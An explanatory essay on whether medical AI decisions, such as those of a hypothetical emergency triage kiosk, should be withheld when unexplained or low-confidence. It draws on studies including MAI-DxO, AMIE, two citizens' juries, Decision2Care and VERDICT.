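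Later evidence mostly supports a weaker version of Rudin's claim. A 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues found no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression in clinical prediction (cited in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, 2026). *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug research tasks in which opaque models were only modestly more accurate. It also describes a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off.

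*XNNTab* (2025) introduced a neural network designed to be interpretable, which outperformed older interpretable models on nearly all of its test datasets. It roughly matched black-box models on several datasets and did worse on others. These results imply that hospitals choosing an older interpretable method may sometimes have given up accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that broad comparisons of interpretable models are scarce because most benchmarks cover general-purpose algorithms.

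Medical images are a harder case. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains there, but thinks developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that models that base their predictions on recognisable medical features can match black boxes when the disease is visible in those features. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may be different when the disease is subtle or varies a lot between patients.

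For a kiosk that relies on vital signs and menu answers, the main obstacle may be commercial. Rudin points out that companies profit from keeping a model secret and that nobody has an obvious way to make money from three rules anyone can copy.

### How AI compares with physicians

Unlike scoring rules, language models can question patients in ordinary speech. If they are also much better than doctors at diagnosis, withholding their decisions could do patients serious harm.

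Microsoft's MAI-DxO produced the widest recent gap in diagnostic accuracy between AI and physicians. It coordinates several AI agents that question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) first described the system, and Science published newer results in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials. If the emergency figures held in practice, withholding 40% of 10,000 decisions at random and leaving them to physicians would add 1,340 wrong diagnoses.

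These results may not hold, because the cases were simulations. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the exchanges were written, and that the software playing the patient could make up an answer when the patient's file didn't contain one. All the emergency patients had been ill enough to be admitted to hospital, and each had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Many people at a triage kiosk have neither. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the listed diagnosis in 13, so the answer key for the rest probably contains mistakes too. The study measured diagnoses and not what happened to patients.

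The physicians also worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases, but the study didn't include them. Most of the system's advantage came from its underlying language model. GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, got 78.9% of the difficult cases right, and Microsoft's coordination added about four points, so a hospital that refused black-box language models would lose nearly all of the benefit.

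Results from real patients are less dramatic. In 2025, 98 people at a Boston clinic typed their symptoms to AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, before an urgent primary care appointment. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the clinicians watching the conversations never had to stop one for safety, though they flagged one hallucination and clarified something in five cases. The eventual diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases and among its first seven in 90%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026). NDTV's *Google AI Medical Assistant Shows Doctor-Level Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that reviewers who didn't know which suggestions came from the AI found its diagnostic reasoning comparable to primary care physicians'. The reviewers found the physicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective, although AMIE had no full medical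 record and couldn't examine anyone.

The clinic had already screened out emergencies, so the AMIE study provides little evidence about a woman with early sepsis. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a result more worrying for triage, in which language models named the final diagnosis accurately but were weaker at listing what else the illness might be. Triage happens when almost nothing is certain, and the woman needed someone to keep a kidney infection among the possible diagnoses.

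### What two citizens' juries chose

Patients bear the harm when decisions are withheld, so their views on trading accuracy for explanations matter. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked two citizens' juries whether AI decisions should be explained even if that makes them less accurate. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, each with 18 members chosen to resemble the English population in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment. They spent five days hearing expert witnesses, questioning them and debating in groups, and each juror was paid £500.

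The jurors considered four uses of AI and chose among three systems for each. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

| Use | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
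|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved. Even so, 86% chose the most accurate system for strokes and 92% chose it for kidneys, while only 22% did so for criminal justice.

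Jurors said that accurate systems would save lives, waste fewer kidneys and free doctors for other work. One pointed out that specialist stroke doctors aren't available 24 hours a day. In the other two scenarios, jurors worried more about bias and thought an explanation would help people do better next time, for example by telling a rejected applicant which skill to work on.

Rueda and others think explanations matter most when patients compete for something scarce. The kidney vote is a problem for that view, since the jurors preferred accuracy even more strongly for kidneys than for strokes. But the jurors' comments suggest that many pictured themselves as the patient who gets the kidney. One group noted, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." The daughter, however, is asking on behalf of someone who lost out. Another juror thought an explanation was "only relevant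 for cases that go wrong and an enquiry is launched", which is the situation the withholding rule is meant for.

The study has other limits. The organisers chose the accuracy levels to make the choice clear rather than to describe real products, and jurors could not vote for a system that was both accurate and explained. They heard from a kidney patient and a stroke support worker in the medical scenarios, but from recruiters and criminal justice experts in the others, which may have made accuracy feel more urgent in medicine. In the kidney scenario, they also expected a doctor to deliver the decision and answer questions, whereas the kiosk has no doctor.

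Members of the public in the Health Foundation's recent workshops also preferred accuracy, though they wanted human oversight too. Doctors may disagree. van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked them to give up any accuracy for it.

### Withholding when the system is unsure

Many systems can estimate how likely they are to be wrong. A hospital can then set a confidence threshold, let the system decide the cases above it, and send the others to a clinician.

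A system called Decision2Care shows how well this can work. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it on the records of 546 patients a Boston hospital had admitted from its emergency department with one of 12 diseases. Decision2Care assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a long series of narrow questions, such as which test to do next or which diagnosis is most likely. Most medical agents built on language models write out their reasoning instead. Fixed rules turn Decision2Care's probabilities into actions. For instance, the system takes the most probable action, and it orders a blood test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 0.5.

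Decision2Care diagnosed 86.5% of the patients correctly, in a median of 2.2 seconds each. Agents that used language models to write out their reasoning scored between 86.1% and 91.7% and took more than 90 seconds. Four physicians had earlier diagnosed 77.6% of a sample of 290 similar cases correctly. For the same mix of diseases, Decision2Care was correct 84.6% of the time.

Decision2Care saves every question, the information it had at the time and the probability it gave each option, so a reviewer can follow a case step by step. One patient had pain in the upper abdomen after surgery to remove the gallbladder. Decision2Care at first gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, even though the gallbladder had been removed, and 0.05 to a blood clot in the lung, which was the correct diagnosis. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan.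 Reviewers can also remove a result and run the case again to see which result changed the diagnosis, though the model that produces the probabilities is still a black box.

Bao and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.70 so that Decision2Care would decide about half the cases itself and send the rest to review. It decided 269 cases and got 265 right (98.5%). The 277 cases sent to review included 67 of its 71 errors. The language model agents could flag doubtful cases about as well by diagnosing each patient five times and checking whether the answers agreed. Doing this for all 546 patients cost between $103 and $399, compared with $1.31 for Decision2Care.

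The system sorts cases excellently, but this might not reduce errors. Decision2Care was wrong in 24.2% of the cases it flagged, and the physicians were wrong in 22.4% of an ordinary mix of cases. If physicians had the same error rate on the flagged cases, they would make about 62 errors there. With the system's four errors on the cases it kept, the total would fall only from 71 to 66. If physicians also found the flagged cases harder and got 30% wrong, the total would rise to 87. Reviewers who could see the system's work might do better than either alone, but Bao and colleagues didn't test that.

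The four confident errors all involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas, and each followed a single imaging report that pushed the confidence above the threshold. One patient had pancreatitis, but the ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the system gave that as its diagnosis. When the researchers removed the imaging report from each case, the system got three of the four right. Another of the four may hardly count as an error, because the system diagnosed the bleeding that a scan had found the day after surgery, while the hospital had recorded the disease that led to the operation.

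The system withheld more decisions when information was missing. When the researchers hid each patient's history, it kept 35.1% of cases and was still right in 97.5% of those. Misleading information was more dangerous. When the researchers replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, the system kept only 4.2% of cases and was wrong in roughly one in six of them.

The study used old records, mostly from one hospital. A confidence of 0.70 might mean something different elsewhere, and Bao and colleagues say each hospital would need to check the scores and thresholds on its own patients. They also say only a trial could show how much the reviews would cost and whether patients would benefit.

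### Withholding when the reasons fail a check

A hospital could instead withhold a decision when the reasons for it are unsound. The middle form of the withholding rule needs this kind of trigger, but existing systems rarely have one. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) introduced VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients qualify for clinical trials. VERDICT shows how software might provide such a trigger.

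A language model first translates the trial's entry rules and the patient's record into separate conditions, such as a diagnosis or a minimum kidney function. It marks each condition as established by the record, filled in by a stated policy, or unknown. A solver, a program that works out logical consequences, then derives the decision, lists the assumptions behind it, and finds the smallest changes that would reverse it, which the paper calls pivotal conditions. Because the solver makes the decision, the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision, provided the translation was right.

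Ordinary language models do badly on this standard. In one test, researchers changed the records of patients whom a model had rejected so that its stated reasons no longer applied, then asked it again. The models reversed their decisions in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the system. Some of the failures may be due to faulty changes to the records, since a clinician who checked a sample judged only about 80% of the altered records valid. Researchers have run similar faithfulness tests on written reasoning, but a hospital could use the result of this one to withhold a decision.

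The researchers also tested consistency by giving the models explicit rules for handling missing information. Even with the most help, the models reached the decision those rules required only 71% to 81% of the time. A patient refused by such a system couldn't be sure it had treated another patient the same way.

VERDICT gives reasons for its decisions and was no less accurate than competing methods. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, its best version was right 90.2% of the time, against 87.9% for the best competing method using the same language model. On a second set of 363 pairs, it again outperformed every competing method. A clinician who compared explanations without knowing their source preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases against one method and 11 of 16 against another, with a few ties.

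VERDICT's mistakes mostly came from gaps in the records. Of the 59 disagreements with the second set's official answers that the researchers examined, 31 arose because VERDICT had filled in missing information differently, and 10 because the language model had misread something. All the patient records were synthetic and tidier than real ones. A panel of language models had supplied the reference answers for the first set, and a clinician checked only a sample. A solver also needs written rules, which trials have for entry, but the kiosk's neural network learned its own.

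But an emergency department does have written protocols. Suppose its protocol treats fever with shivering as urgent, and the kiosk never asks about shivering. A system like VERDICT would list "no shivering" among its assumptions and show that the woman's priority would change if the assumption were false. The kiosk could then ask her about shivering, or withhold the ranking and tell a nurse what to ask. The question would take seconds, rather than the minutes needed for a full assessment.

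### Why low confidence and missing reasons are different

Both triggers send patients to a nurse, but for different reasons. Low confidence means that the decision is more likely to be wrong. A missing explanation means that nobody could defend it properly afterwards, even if it is right. The VERDICT paper makes the same point when it says that "better calibration or higher accuracy" doesn't make a decision accountable. (Calibration is how well a system's confidence matches how often it is right.)

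A system can assign high confidence to a decision without good medical reasons for it. The kiosk's network might have given priority 4 a probability of 0.95 because most people in its training data who chose "back pain" went home. A confidence threshold would have let that ranking through, just as Decision2Care's threshold let through a decision about a pancreatitis patient whose ultrasound report pointed to the gallbladder. A check on the medical reasons might have stopped the kiosk's ranking, because back pain does not explain a fever and a fast pulse.

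A decision can also be fully explained and still be doubtful. Under a scoring rule that sends anyone with five points straight to a nurse, a patient with four points and a pulse of exactly 90 would have to wait, for a clear reason. But if the sensor read one beat too low, the patient should have scored five and gone straight to a nurse. Taking the pulse again would help that patient more than further explanation.

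Withholding doubtful decisions can reduce errors if clinicians do better than the system on those cases. Withholding unexplained decisions has no such advantage unless they are also wrong more often, and nobody seems to have measured whether they are. If they aren't, a hospital that withholds them accepts more errors so that it can defend its decisions.

The hospital could find out whether withholding rankings prevents errors by running a check on the kiosk's rankings from last year and having nurses rank the same patients without knowing the outcomes. Suppose 1,000 rankings fail the check. If the kiosk got 120 of them wrong and the nurses got 100 wrong, withholding those rankings would have prevented 20 errors. If the kiosk got only 50 wrong and the nurses still got 100 wrong, withholding them would have caused 50 more errors.
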